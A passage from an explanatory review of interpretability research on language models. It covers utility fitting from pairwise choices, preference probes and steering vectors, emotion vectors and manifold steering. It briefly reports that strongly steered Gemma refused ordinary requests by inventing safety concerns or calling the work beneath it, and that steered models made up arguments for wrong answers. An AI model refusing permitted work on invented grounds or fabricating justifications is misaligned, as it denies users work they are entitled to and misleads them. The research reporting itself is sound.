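But a distribution over the next number is different from a distribution over the mean. After 100 numbers with a standard deviation of 100, an ideal observer's uncertainty about the mean is about 100/√100 = 10. After 400 numbers, it is 5. The standard deviation for the next number falls only from 100.5 to 100.1, because most of it comes from the randomness of the numbers themselves. The curves in activation space show which mean and spread the model predicts, but not how sure the model is about the mean, which a belief about the mean would have to include.

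A linear field probe could test whether the model represents its uncertainty. After a softmax, the scores $f(x, \mu)$ already form a probability distribution over possible means. If the model represents its uncertainty, this distribution should narrow at roughly the ideal rate as the list grows, provided the grid is finer than steps of 50. The probes so far only had to pick the correct mean from nine options, which they could do accurately even if the model represented only a point estimate.

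The estimate is also hard to separate from the prediction of the next token. Different combinations of mean and standard deviation always give different predictions, as different beliefs did in the process that produced the fractal. The number lists offer a way to separate the two, because the token after every number is a comma, whatever the mean. If activations at the numbers also lay on a curve ordered by the mean, and if changing them there altered later predictions in the right way, the model would be storing the mean for future use.

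Even then, the belief would only be about the source of a list of numbers. Sarfati and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only numerical settings, and that continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language. A field over the possible positions of a lost key, or the possible motives of a character in a story, would need labels that nobody yet knows how to supply.

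## How a preference vector is estimated from choices

Researchers train a preference probe on labels taken from the model's own choices, because no database records what a language model prefers. They offer the model many pairs of options, fit a utility to each option so that the utilities predict the choices, and then look for a direction in activation space that predicts the utilities. Gilg and colleagues did this with two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. The options were tasks that a user might give a chatbot, and the model had to carry out the task it picked.

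### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed the method using 500 short descriptions of events, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They asked 23 models which of two events each would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, because a model's sampled answers vary.

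If a model picks a poem over a spreadsheet seven times in ten, a fixed ranking can't describe its choices. A random-utility model can. It assumes that the utility of each option varies from one choice to the next, and that the chooser picks whichever option is higher at that moment. Mazeika and colleagues use the version named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which the utility of each option $i$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. The difference between two independent normal quantities is also normal, which gives

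$$P = \Phi(g/s), \qquad g = \mu_A - \mu_B, \qquad s = \sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

where $P$ is the probability of choosing option A over option B, $g$ is the gap between their mean utilities, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

Suppose the poem's mean utility is 1 higher than the spreadsheet's, and each utility has a variance of 1. The difference has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. Since 1/1.41 is 0.71, the model picks the poem with probability Φ(0.71), or about 0.76. With variances of 1 and 7, the same gap gives a probability of 0.64. Other assumptions about the noise give slightly different curves. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that noise with a Gumbel distribution leads to Luce's choice rule. For two options, the probability under this rule is the logistic function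 of the gap, so a gap of 1 gives 0.73.

Researchers observe only the choices, so they infer the utilities by finding the means and variances that make those choices most probable. Suppose a model picks A over B 76 percent of the time, and B over C 76 percent of the time. With variances of 1, mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce both figures. They also imply that A should beat C 92 percent of the time, which researchers can check with new choices. If C usually beat A instead, no set of three mean utilities could fit all three results.

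Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples for the largest models, and the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices better for larger models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used the same kind of fit, which predicted held-out choices with more than 85 percent accuracy in all 28 cases.

A utility has meaning only relative to the others. The predictions don't change if you add 5 to every mean, or if you double every mean and every standard deviation. A negative utility therefore doesn't mean that a model would rather do nothing, and a utility of 3 in one model isn't comparable to a utility of 3 in another. This is why researchers mostly report correlations, which don't depend on the zero point or the scale.

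Five hundred options make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask about repeatedly. Mazeika and colleagues start with a random selection of pairs, fit utilities to the choices, and then ask about pairs of options that have similar utilities and have appeared in few comparisons so far. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on Gilg and colleagues' project, used about 15 comparisons per task. Utilities from repeated runs correlated with the original ones at 0.94.

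### What the choices measure

When a model has no clear preference, its answer often depends on the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues found that in these cases GPT-4o tended to answer "A", whichever option came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". They asked every question in both orders and averaged the results, which turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 split. Averaging made the utilities fit the choices better, and they concluded that models use a constant answer to express indifference.

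A position habit could also hide a weak preference. Suppose the gap between two options is 0.2, which should give a choice probability of 0.56, but a habit adds 3 to whichever option comes first. The model would then pick the first option about 98 percent of the time in either order, and the preferred option's choice rate, averaged over both orders, would be 0.51. Averaging is still the right correction, but it can't separate a model with no preference from one whose habit is stronger than its preference.

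It is also unclear how much a model's choice between two descriptions predicts its other behavior, since the model doesn't receive what it picks. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether fitted utilities affect the quality of a model's work. The prompt presented a task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Judges then compared the two entries. The paper calls its result a utility-behavior gap. However, Mazeika and colleagues found that choices did carry over to open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Fitted utilities seem to predict which outcome a model will pick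 better than how well it will work to get that outcome.

Gilg and colleagues avoid part of this problem, because their models had to do the tasks they chose.

### From utilities to a vector

The 6,000 tasks came from real ChatGPT conversations, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests, and requests that set one value against another. The probe was fitted on 4,000 tasks, tuned on 1,000 and tested on the remaining 1,000. The test used choices from a separate run.

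To collect activations, the researchers gave the model each task by itself and recorded the activation at the end-of-turn token, which closes the user's message before the model starts its answer. For Qwen, they used a slightly later token, the last one before the answer. Layer 32 of 62 worked best for Gemma.

They then fitted a linear probe to the utilities by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

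$$\sum_i (\mu_i - w \cdot x_i - b)^2 + \alpha \lVert w \rVert^2$$

where $\mu_i$ is the fitted utility of task $i$, $x_i$ is its activation, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty, which is essential here. A Gemma activation has 5,376 entries and there are only 4,000 training tasks, so without it the probe could reproduce every utility exactly, noise included. The precise value of $\alpha$ mattered little, and the correlation stayed between 0.862 and 0.870 while $\alpha$ varied by a factor of about 20. The weight vector $w$ is the preference vector.

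Mazeika and colleagues had already trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each utility. In larger models, these probes predicted choices nearly as well as the utilities themselves did. Gilg and colleagues asked whether such a probe measures preference or only something correlated with it.

The end-of-turn token seems to affect the choice itself. Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, then copied in the end-of-turn activations from a prompt with the same tasks in reverse order. This reversed 57 percent of Gemma's choices. When they copied the activation at only one layer, the effect was strong only from layers 28 to 34. In a smaller set of prompts, the copied activations reversed 84 percent of choices. That fell to 31 percent when the receiving prompt contained two unrelated tasks, so the activations carried more than the position of the preferred task.

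### Evaluative and descriptive representations

A probe can predict utilities without measuring preference. If a model likes mathematics, a probe that detects mathematics will give high scores to the model's favourite tasks. Gilg and colleagues call a representation evaluative if it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context, and descriptive if it represents some other property of the thing. A representation of whether a task is a mathematics problem is descriptive, because it stays the same if the model comes to dislike mathematics.

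The researchers require an evaluative representation to predict the model's preferences across tasks and contexts, change when the model's evaluation of a task changes, and affect the model's choices when they steer with it.

### Predicting preferences for new tasks

On new tasks, the probe's scores correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen, which means they explained about 75 and 89 percent of the variance. Gilg and colleagues then trained probes on 13 of 14 topics and tested them on the remaining one. A probe that had only learned which topics the model likes would have little basis for predicting utilities on a new topic, but the correlations fell only slightly, to 0.834 and 0.872.

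The baseline was a probe trained on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into a vector summarising its content. Both preference probes beat this baseline, and by a larger margin on new topics. So they were detecting more than the topic and other information that is as easy to extract from the encoder's output as from the language model's activations.

A result in the earlier report suggests that accurate prediction still isn't enough to show that a probe has found a model's own preferences. The base version of Gemma was trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant, so there is no obvious reason for it to share the assistant's preferences. Yet a probe on its activations predicted the assistant's utilities with a correlation of 0.63. The report offers two explanations. The base model may represent what each character in a text values, and assistant training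 may reuse that ability. Or the base model may have complex descriptive features that happen to match the assistant's preferences.

### Tracking a change of preference

A better test changes the model's preferences while keeping the tasks the same. When Gilg and colleagues added "You adore cheese" to the prompt, Gemma chose tasks about cheese more often, and when they added "You hate cheese", it chose them less often. The probe's scores for those tasks changed too, and the correlation between the two changes was about 0.95. The correlation was still 0.88 when the prompt combined a love of one thing with a dislike of another, such as loving cheese but finding mathematics tedious, and the tasks involved both.

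In a finer test, they wrote ten-sentence biographies for the model and changed only one sentence, from an interest in some subject to a dislike of it. In 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen, the probe's score changed more for the task related to that subject than for any of the other 49 tasks.

The largest change came from a prompt that told the model to be Damien Kross, a character who enjoys cruelty. The researchers paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic and added a reply that complied. In Gemma's default role, the score at the end of the reply was on average 4.52 points lower for harmful requests than for harmless ones. Under the evil persona, it was 1.15 points higher. A probe on the text encoder, given the same conversations, scored harmful requests lower in both cases, by 3.23 in the default role and 1.01 under the evil persona. A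 control persona called Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences, shrank the difference but didn't reverse it.

The encoder's difference still moved by 2.2 points, against 5.7 for Gemma's, so the wording of the conversation may account for a good part of the change. The clean reversal also appeared only in Gemma, at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and at both places in Qwen, the difference shrank towards zero. A change of sign isn't unique to language models' internal valuations, since an instruction to lie reversed the encoder's scores for true and false statements. The cheese and biography tests worked in both models, though their results are less dramatic.

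### Steering choices

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues showed Gemma two tasks, added the vector at the tokens of one task and subtracted it at the tokens of the other. They used layer 23 and scaled the vector to 6 percent of the average length of an activation there. Gemma then picked the task with the added vector about 99 percent of the time. When they reversed the signs, it picked that same task about 1 percent of the time. The effect was about as strong when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and a random direction of the same length had no effect. The researchers chose 6 percent after seeing the results, but the effect is too large for this to matter much.

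Steering only one task had about half the effect. When both tasks were harmless, subtracting the vector from one could make Gemma always choose the other, but adding it to one made Gemma only slightly more likely to choose that task. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma already values most harmless tasks highly, which leaves little room for an increase.

In the earlier report, steering shifted choices by only about 17 percent, even though the test used pairs on which Gemma was undecided. That vector came from layer 31, the best layer for reading preferences, but the later tests found strong effects on choices mainly from layers 17 to 26. The choice of layer probably explains much of the difference between the results.

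The same steering method failed on Qwen, so for now the causal evidence for the preference vector comes only from Gemma. Qwen's probe was more accurate than Gemma's, but steering moved the choice probability by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Pushes as large as twice the length of an activation raised this to 0.17 at most. Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts, and other researchers have found that steering along one direction is weaker in such models. The Qwen test also used only ten pairs.

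Even in Gemma, steering shows only that the vector can change a choice. When Gilg and colleagues removed the component along the vector from the activations, 98 to 99 percent of choices stayed the same. They think Gemma can choose using other directions that carry the same information. They found some evidence for this when they trained a new probe after the removal. It predicted utilities almost as well as before on familiar topics, although it did badly on new ones.

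Oddly, removing random directions had a larger effect than removing the preference vector, changing between 4 and 25 percent of choices. Perhaps ordinary activations have almost no component along the preference vector, in which case removing it would change very little, while steering would push activations well outside their normal range.

### One vector, several personas

Gilg and colleagues fitted separate utilities for Gemma in seven roles: the default Assistant, Aura, a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker and an evil character named Damien Kross. They then applied the Assistant's vector to Gemma's activations in the other six roles.

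The vector predicted the utilities of all six personas better than the Assistant's own utilities did, which should not happen if it contained only the Assistant's tastes. For example, the evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's utilities but +0.243 with the vector's scores. The same comparison was positive for all 42 combinations of one persona's probe and another's activations. Steering with the Assistant's vector also moved the other personas' choices from about 0.05 to about 0.95 on average.

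Prediction transfers across personas, but only weakly for some. A correlation of 0.243 explains about 6 percent of the variance in the evil persona's utilities. Among the six personas other than the Assistant, a probe's scores matched the utilities of the persona that supplied its training data (average correlation 0.67) more closely than those of the persona that produced the activations (0.43). Training on four personas instead of one improved transfer, raising the average correlation from 0.49 to 0.71 with the number of tasks held at 2,000.

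The result for the evil persona also depends on details of the method. The correlation was −0.16 in the earlier report, which used the same character but a slightly different layer and token.

Researchers can also train a character into a model's weights instead of describing it in a prompt. Gilg and colleagues tried eleven such versions of Llama-3.1-8B, and a probe trained on the ordinary model beat the baseline on all of them. But when they trained Qwen to be a sadist, the predictions of a probe trained on the ordinary model correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and those of a probe trained on the sadist correlated at +0.05 with the ordinary model's. They note that this failure and the failure of steering both occurred in their larger model, which may have room to keep the preferences of different personas separate. If so, the sharing found in Gemma may not extend to the leading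 models of late 2026.

Gilg and colleagues described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas" in their ICML abstract. In the current version of the paper, they claim only that some preference information transfers between personas, which fits the evidence better.

### Preference, approval or compliance

The preference vector also separates true statements from false ones. Gilg and colleagues used statements that both Gemma and Qwen could reliably judge, and presented each one either as something for the model to say or as an answer it had already given. The average scores of true and false statements were 1.9 standard deviations apart in Gemma and 1.27 in Qwen. If the scores are normally distributed, these figures correspond to AUROCs of about 0.91 and 0.82, which would be respectable for a truth probe.

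The researchers count this as a success, since an honest assistant should prefer saying true things. But we would also expect this result if the vector measured correctness, or approval in general.

There is evidence that models have such a general signal. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They took the direction along which its layer 28 activations varied most, and found that positions along it correlated at 0.89 with the model's answers. Steering along this direction changed how the model rated the sentiment of news headlines. It also changed the model's choices between words like "correct" and "incorrect", but not between "apple" and "banana".

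Lu and colleagues call this direction the Valence-Assent Axis, because it seems to represent both what is good and what is true. For simple claims about alphabetical order, positions along it had a correlation of 0.995 with positions along a separate truth direction. Two different directions can produce such a high correlation, because true and false claims form two groups, and positions along any two directions that separate the groups widely will be highly correlated. The steering results are more convincing, because they show that a direction found from opinions affected what the model accepted as fact. When the researchers pushed the model towards a wrong answer, it often made up an argument for it, for example that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". The overlap between validity and plausibility that Bertolazzi and colleagues found could have the same source.

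Correctness in the narrow sense can't explain the preference vector, because a request for a poem is neither true nor false. The vector's scores for true and false statements also depend on the role. When a prompt told Gemma that it was a compulsive liar, the gap between true and false statements, measured at the end of the user's message, went from +1.9 to −1.84 standard deviations, so false statements scored higher. The vector could still represent what the current character approves of, which is hard to distinguish from preference when characters mostly choose what they approve of. It would help to test tasks that a character approves of but wouldn't choose. For example, a slacker might agree that a difficult proof is worth writing and still pick something easier.

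The vector may instead measure compliance with the persona prompt. Gilg and colleagues reply that they trained it without any persona prompt, though they admit that a compliance feature could still correlate with the Assistant's preferences. Their best argument is that the evil persona picked a harmless task over a harmful one, against its instructions, when they added the vector to the harmless task and subtracted it from the harmful one. More compliance should have made it pick the harmful task. Steering also worked when the persona prompt was in an earlier message, with choice probabilities ranging from 0.10 to 0.90.

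A prompt about loving mathematics and hating cheese doesn't specify what to do with a mathematics problem about cheese, but the probe still tracked what Gemma did. In open-ended conversation, strong steering in either direction made Gemma turn down ordinary requests. It invented safety concerns when steered in the negative direction and described the work as beneath it when steered in the positive direction. Steering also affected safety-relevant behaviour more generally.

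These replies are evidence against simple compliance, but a vector that marked a task as the thing to do next would also pass the steering test. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out every explanation based on instruction following or on how much a task stands out in its context. The cheese prompts are evidence against the second kind of explanation, because "You hate cheese" draws as much attention to cheese as "You adore cheese" does, yet it lowers the scores.

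### Directions from raters' judgements

Many papers on "preference directions" study people's preferences among a model's answers, rather than the model's own preferences. Developers collect pairs of answers, ask raters to choose the better one, and fit a reward model to the choices. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer is the logistic function of the difference between the two answers' rewards. This is again a random-utility model, here with the raters' utilities. A direction fitted to the same data also describes the raters' preferences, which the model may represent without sharing.

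In *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, La Cava and Tagarelli (2025) computed each preference vector from only 100 pairs of answers, as the difference between the mean activations for chosen and rejected answers. They then added the vector to the activations of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A vector from mathematics answers raised scores on a mathematics test by about 14 percent on average, for example from 0.72 to 0.82 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A vector from programming answers raised programming scores by about 22 percent. These figures come from the best steering settings on shortened tests, so they probably overstate the method's benefit somewhat.

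In both subjects, the chosen answer was usually the more correct one, so the vectors may point towards correct or careful work. The result is not evidence that they measure how much a model wants to do mathematics.

In ordinary conversation, raters' preferences are much harder to read from activations. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) tested whether probes trained on a 2.6-billion-parameter model could identify the reply a person had chosen. A linear probe was right 61.5 percent of the time and a small nonlinear network 64.9 percent. Always picking the longer reply would have been right 51.8 percent of the time.

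The first version of Kirin's paper reported 95.2 percent accuracy for another network, but the preferred reply always came first in that test, and the network had learned to favour the first reply. When Kirin repeated the test with the preferred reply second, accuracy fell to 19.2 percent. Averaging over both orders gave 64.7 percent. Position bias can distort the output of a network trained to read activations as badly as it distorts a model's own choices.

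Kirin also points out a limit of linear probes. A probe on the difference between two activations computes

$$w \cdot (h_1 - h_2) = w \cdot h_1 - w \cdot h_2$$

so it always gives each reply a score of its own and compares the scores. It can't detect a preference that exists only in the comparison, like the advantage of rock over scissors. Gilg and colleagues build in the same assumption one step earlier, when they fit a single utility to each task. If Gemma liked a task only next to certain alternatives, this would appear as a poor fit between utilities and choices, and no probe trained on the utilities could recover it.

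Training a model on raters' preferences doesn't always make those preferences easier to read from its activations. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compares six training methods on three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. KTO and GRPO made chosen and rejected answers easier to separate with a linear probe. PPO and SimPO had little effect, while DPO and ORPO made separation worse in two of the models. ORPO badly damaged one of these, a Llama model whose score for answer quality fell from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10. But DPO slightly improved the same model's score, to 6.45, while making the preferences harder to read. A probe for raters' preferences is therefore a poor measure of how much a model has learned to act on them.

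### Emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic predicted and changed the preferences of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with vectors they made without using any choices (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion. To get each emotion's vector, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

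To show its preferences, the model chose between every pair of 64 activities, with each pair presented in both orders. Its choices were converted to Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. When two activities are 200 Elo points apart, the model chooses the higher-scoring one with probability 0.76, the same as for the utility gap of 1 in the earlier example. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, formatting data into tables scored 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

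The researchers next asked the model how it would feel about each activity, and measured its activations along the emotion vectors at the words that named the activity. Scores along the "blissful" vector correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and scores along the "hostile" vector at −0.74. These correlations are strikingly strong for vectors that came from stories, although with 171 emotions and 64 activities, some vectors would match the model's preferences fairly well by chance.

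The steering experiment is less open to that objection. Sofroniew and colleagues added an emotion vector to the activations at the words for half of the activities, then measured all the preferences again. "Blissful" raised the Elo scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. An activity 212 points above another wins 77 percent of the time, and one 303 points below wins 15 percent. Across 35 vectors, the better a vector predicted preferences, the more it changed them, with a correlation of 0.85. The added vectors were large, at half the average length of an activation, and were applied across several layers.

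These vectors might still describe the activities rather than the model's evaluation of them. Defrauding elderly people is a hostile act whether or not the model wants to do it, and adding "blissful" to an activity may change what the model takes the activity to be. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors represent whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, not a lasting state of the assistant. The preference experiment used only the model's default role, in which it dislikes hostile activities. Repeating it with a character like Damien Kross would help separate description from evaluation. If the character chose hostile activities and they still scored high on the "hostile" vector, the vector would be describing the activities, and its correlation with preference would reverse.

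## Changing a belief by changing activations

Researchers test whether the information a probe reads affects what a model does by changing the activations while the model is running and comparing its behaviour with and without the change. Everything else stays the same, so any difference beyond sampling randomness must come from the change.

### The standard procedure

Most steering vectors, like the simplest truth directions, are differences of means. Researchers take the mean activation on prompts that express a concept and subtract the mean on prompts that don't. While the model processes a new prompt, they add the resulting vector $d$ at one layer, which changes the activation from $v$ to $v + m\,d$. The number $m$ sets the strength, and a negative $m$ pushes the activation away from the concept. Researchers usually try several layers and strengths, then measure the effect on fresh prompts.

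Almost any large change to the activations alters the output somehow, so researchers also add a random vector of the same length for comparison. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tested a vector meant to make the open model Gemma-2-9B-IT explain things by analogy. The vector raised the outputs' score from about 3.22 to 3.94, while random vectors left it at 3.22.

Random vectors sometimes change a model's behaviour too, so a steering vector's results should be compared with a random vector's rather than with the unsteered model's. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards or away from social events in stories. At the two strengths where steering worked in both directions, a random vector made such events about 7 and 8 percentage points less frequent. Compared with the random vector, the steering vector raised their frequency by 24 and 34 points, and lowered it by 18 and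 25 when reversed. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) switched models between Chinese and English, and random vectors pushed some of the larger Qwen models noticeably towards English.

A random vector can also be too weak a control. In a space of 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in size, so a random vector hardly moves an activation along any particular direction that later layers use. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) found random vectors too weak and used shuffled versions of the model's own representations instead. The effects of the real and shuffled versions on accuracy differed by an average of only 2.9 percent.

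### Examples as evidence, steering as a prior

Examples in the prompt can also change a model's behaviour. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose that examples and steering vectors both change a model's belief in a concept. In their main experiments, the concept was a type of character, such as a psychopath or a moral nihilist. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether various statements were something it would say. Before each question, the prompt contained up to 128 similar questions, answered as the character would answer them. The character's answer was "Yes" to half of the statements and "No" to the other half, so a general tendency to say yes would not be mistaken for adopting the character.

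By Bayes's rule, the odds of a concept after some evidence are its prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the evidence fits the concept than its absence. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and each example in the prompt adds to the evidence term. Now suppose that the log-odds are a linear function of the activation, $w \cdot v$ plus a constant. Adding $m\,d$ to the activation then raises the log-odds by $m\,(w \cdot d)$, whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat steering as a change in the prior. Their full formula is

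$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

where $p(c \mid x)$ is the probability of the concept $c$ given the prompt $x$, which they equate with the probability that the model answers in character. The strength of steering is $m$, and $a$ is the effect of one unit of strength. The constant $b$ is the log prior odds without steering. $N$ is the number of examples, $\gamma$ is the weight of the evidence, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less than the one before. The researchers fit $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the model's behaviour, separately for each model and concept.

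Suppose that $a$ = 2, $b$ = −6, $\gamma$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 0.5. The log-odds are then $2m - 6 + \sqrt{N}$, which gives these probabilities of answering in character:

| Examples | No steering ($m$ = 0) | Steering ($m$ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Steering adds 2 to the log-odds in every row, but it raises the probability by less than 0.02 in the first row and by 0.38 in the second. The sudden shifts in behaviour happen near log-odds of 0, where the model is equally likely to answer in or out of character. Setting the formula to 0 gives the number of examples at which this happens:

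$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

In the example, the crossover comes at 36 examples without steering, 16 with a steering strength of 1, and 64 with a steering strength of −1.

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to the results for some strengths and predicted the results for the others. Across five characters, the predicted probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 with the actual ones. The correlation for the crossover points was 0.97, which is more impressive because many of the probabilities were close to 1 and easy to predict. In Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the correlations for the crossover points were 0.91 and 0.97. The formula also worked for the larger Llama-3.1-70B, with an overall correlation of 0.98, although that model needed only a few examples to take on a character.

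The formula holds only for moderate steering strengths. Llama's behaviour followed it up to a strength of about 3 for some characters and 1.5 for others. With much stronger steering, the answers drifted towards fifty-fifty even after many examples. Steering typically worked at only one or a few layers, and layer 12 worked best in the smaller Llama model. Steering had no clear effect on another model, Phi-4-mini.

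Good predictions don't establish that the vector changes a prior, because the formula only requires the vector to add a constant to the log-odds. A single extra piece of evidence would do the same, with a likelihood ratio of $e^2$, or about 7.4, in the worked example. The formula also requires the constant to be the same in every context, but the next section describes conversations in which a vector's effect reverses.

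There is better evidence that the vector carries information about the character. Because the right answer was "Yes" for some statements and "No" for others, later layers had to combine the vector's effect with the content of each statement. But this is a belief about who is answering, like the beliefs about authors in earlier sections, not about the world.

Bigelow and colleagues found one result that fits the theory badly and that they can't yet explain. When they scaled two steering vectors to the same length, the one computed from prompts with several examples had a weaker effect than the one computed without them. If examples and steering move activations in the same way, the vector from prompts with examples should work at least as well.

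### Where straight lines fail

Adding a vector moves an activation along a straight line, but the activations for a continuous quantity often lie on a curve. For example, if they lie on a quarter circle of radius 1 from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the steering vector from the first end to the second is (−1, 1). Adding half of this vector to (1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5), which is off the curve because it is only 0.71 from the circle's centre. The curve's midpoint is (0.71, 0.71).

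The effect of leaving the curve depends on how later layers read the activation. For the runner on the circular track, the activation's angle set where the field peaked and its length set the peak's height. If later layers read the activation this way, (0.5, 0.5) puts the peak in the right place but makes it too low, so the probabilities are too spread out.

Sarfati and colleagues found this pattern with lists of numbers. Moving halfway along the straight line between means of 300 and 700 widened the spread of the predictions, but following the curve did not. Steering with the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300 also changed the spread. A path that followed the probe vectors from one mean to the next kept the spread steady, but only between about 300 and 500.

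A wide distribution can still be natural, though. When the numbers in the prompt switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's own activations passed through a region of high uncertainty. In the belief triangles of the small transformers, the point halfway between two corners represents a valid belief, that the two states are equally likely. A straight line may therefore be closer to the right path when a researcher wants the model to be unsure whether the mean is 300 or 700, though not when the aim is to have it predict numbers around 500 with the usual spread.

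*Curveball Steering* (2026) measures how curved a space of activations is by dividing the distance between two points along its surface by the straight-line distance between them. For the quarter circle, the ratio is 1.57/1.41, or about 1.11. The paper reports such distortions in activations for four concepts and concludes that steering should follow the surface.

### Steering along a manifold

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared steering Llama-3.1-8B along straight and curved paths through its activation space. They used questions with ordered answers, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, then fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve was a loop. To steer from one day to another, they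 replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along either the curve or the straight line between the two days.

The probability moved in order through the days in between along the curve, but jumped between days that aren't neighbours along the straight line. Near the middle of the line, unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any single day. A circle shows why a jump can happen. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) runs through the centre, so the activation points towards the start until it reaches the centre and towards the end after that, never towards anything in between.

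Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve through the model's ordinary output probabilities to measure how natural the outputs were. They then added up how far the outputs were from this curve during steering.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, the curved paths stayed 2.8 times closer to natural outputs than the straight ones. Part of this advantage comes from how the paths are constructed, because the curve passes through the average activations for the answers in between, while the straight line uses only the two endpoints. Both paths end at the same activation, so the curve has no advantage when the goal is only to change "Monday" to "Friday".

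A test in the other direction is more convincing. Wurgaft and colleagues used optimisation to search for activations that would produce natural outputs at every step, without using the activation curve as a target. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with that curve, the paths they found scored 0.75 to 0.78 for days, months and letters, and 0.47 for ages. Straight lines scored 0.23 to 0.42. They limited the search to 32 dimensions chosen because they contain much of the variation in the activations, which probably made a match more likely.

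The method also works in two dimensions. In another experiment, the prompt was a random walk over words arranged in a five-by-five grid, and the model learned the grid from the order of the words. The activations formed a curved sheet. Moving the activations along the sheet in one direction changed the model's vertical position on the grid but left its horizontal position almost unchanged.

### Beliefs during a story

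A reader of a story has to follow several things at once, and a new sentence can change all of them. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust from 0 to 10. For each emotion, they averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. In one story, a boy falls into a hole and finds scared creatures trapped in a cave. The happiness rating drops when he falls, the sadness rating rises when he finds the creatures, and both changes reverse when he frees them.

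The researchers also ran the stories without any questions and trained linear probes to predict the ratings from the activations at layer 9. On new stories, the typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodfire's *Meandering on Manifolds*, a shorter account of the same work, cites the probes' accuracy as evidence that the ratings reflect the model's true beliefs. The accuracy shows that the activations contain the information before anyone asks for it. But the probes learned to predict the ratings, so they could be just as accurate if the ratings only reflected how people usually describe such stories.

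An average rating also omits how the model distributes probability across the possible ratings, which a belief would include. An average of 5 for sadness could mean that the model gives a high probability to "moderately sad", or that it gives equal probabilities to 0 and 10.

Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and steering towards other emotions had similar side effects. The researchers used the ratings to make a low-dimensional map of the emotions. The distance between two emotions on this map correlated with the effect of steering one on the rating of the other. The correlation was 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres. The paper describes these side effects as unintended, but some of them may be appropriate, since a reader who comes to see a story as sadder should usually also see it as less happy. To distinguish a clumsy intervention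 from a coherent change of belief, a researcher would need to know how much each rating ought to change.

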